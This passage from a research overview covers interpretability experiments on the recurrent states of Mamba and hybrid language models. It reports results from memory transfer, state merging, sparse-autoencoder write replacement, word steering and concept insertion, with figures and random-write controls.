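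| Memory given to the 9B model | Average loss, nats per token |
|---|---|
| None | 3.25 |
| Translated cache only | 3.12 |
| Translated cache, copied states and convolution inputs | 2.29 |
| Its own, from reading the text | 2.16 |
| Translated cache, states and convolution inputs from another book | 3.32 |

Another book's memory did not help, so the benefit did not come from just any realistic state. The larger model evidently used information about the specific text. But the test does not separate the effect of the recurrent states from that of the convolution inputs, and average loss does not show whether any particular fact survived the transfer.

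States of separately read documents can also be merged. In one Mamba layer with fixed inputs, the state after two documents is the state from the first, decayed by the second, plus the state from the second alone. *PICASO* (2025) builds on this rule and averages over different orders so that document order does not affect the result. In a deep model the rule is only approximate, for the same reason that Ramesh's subtraction fails. *Studying the Soupability of Documents in State Space Models* (2025) reports that Mamba-2 models trained on merged states can combine facts from them to answer questions.

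### Replacing single writes

Young made much smaller edits to the state using *WriteSAE*, a sparse autoencoder whose features have the same shape as one token's write. In one head of a layer in Qwen3.5-0.8B, Young replaced single writes with the feature most active at that token. At 92.4% of 4,851 positions, this changed the final predictions less than deleting the write did. The figure was 88.1% in Mamba-2-370m, but only 48% in Qwen3.5-4B, which is no better than chance.

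Young then tried to make the smaller Qwen model produce chosen words by adding writes at three consecutive positions, each three times as large as the model's own. For words the model initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th, the share of continuations containing the word rose from 33.3% to 100% in 300 trials. Over all 1,200 trials, which also included other kinds of words, it rose from 8.3% to 25.0%. These totals imply that the edit never produced the target word in the other 900 trials. Writes six times as large as the model's own lowered the overall rate to 16.7%. The same method had no effect on Mamba-2.

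Such experiments need random writes as a control. Across 20 passages, deleting the writes associated with one class of features raised the loss by only 0.005 bits per token, while random writes of the same size raised it by 0.226. If an edit damages the model's answers about other facts, the cause may therefore be the size of the disturbance rather than overlapping keys.

### Naming an edited concept and using it

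An edit can make a model output a word without changing how it reasons. Wang and Reid inserted a concept into the recurrent state and prompted each model to name it, supplying the beginning of the answer. The concept was the top prediction in 93 of 99 trials with the hybrid Nemotron-3.5 and 49 of 101 with Mamba-3, but only 4 of 99 with Mamba-2 and none with the original Mamba.

In a harder test, the model had to use the new concept to answer a question. If the edit replaces Einstein with Newton and the question asks for a first name, the answer should be "Isaac". When Wang and Reid used the steering method that worked best for naming, the models often answered with the new concept, "Newton", instead. On Mamba-3, their most successful edit of the state alone gave the requested answer in 19 of 90 trials, compared with 1 of 90 for random directions. The unedited model answered only 27 of the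 90 original questions correctly, so its ability to answer such questions probably limited the result.

"Where is Alice?" is therefore too weak a test of the edit that moves Alice to the office. A better test would be to state that the office is on the second floor and the garden on the ground floor, and then ask which floor Alice is on.
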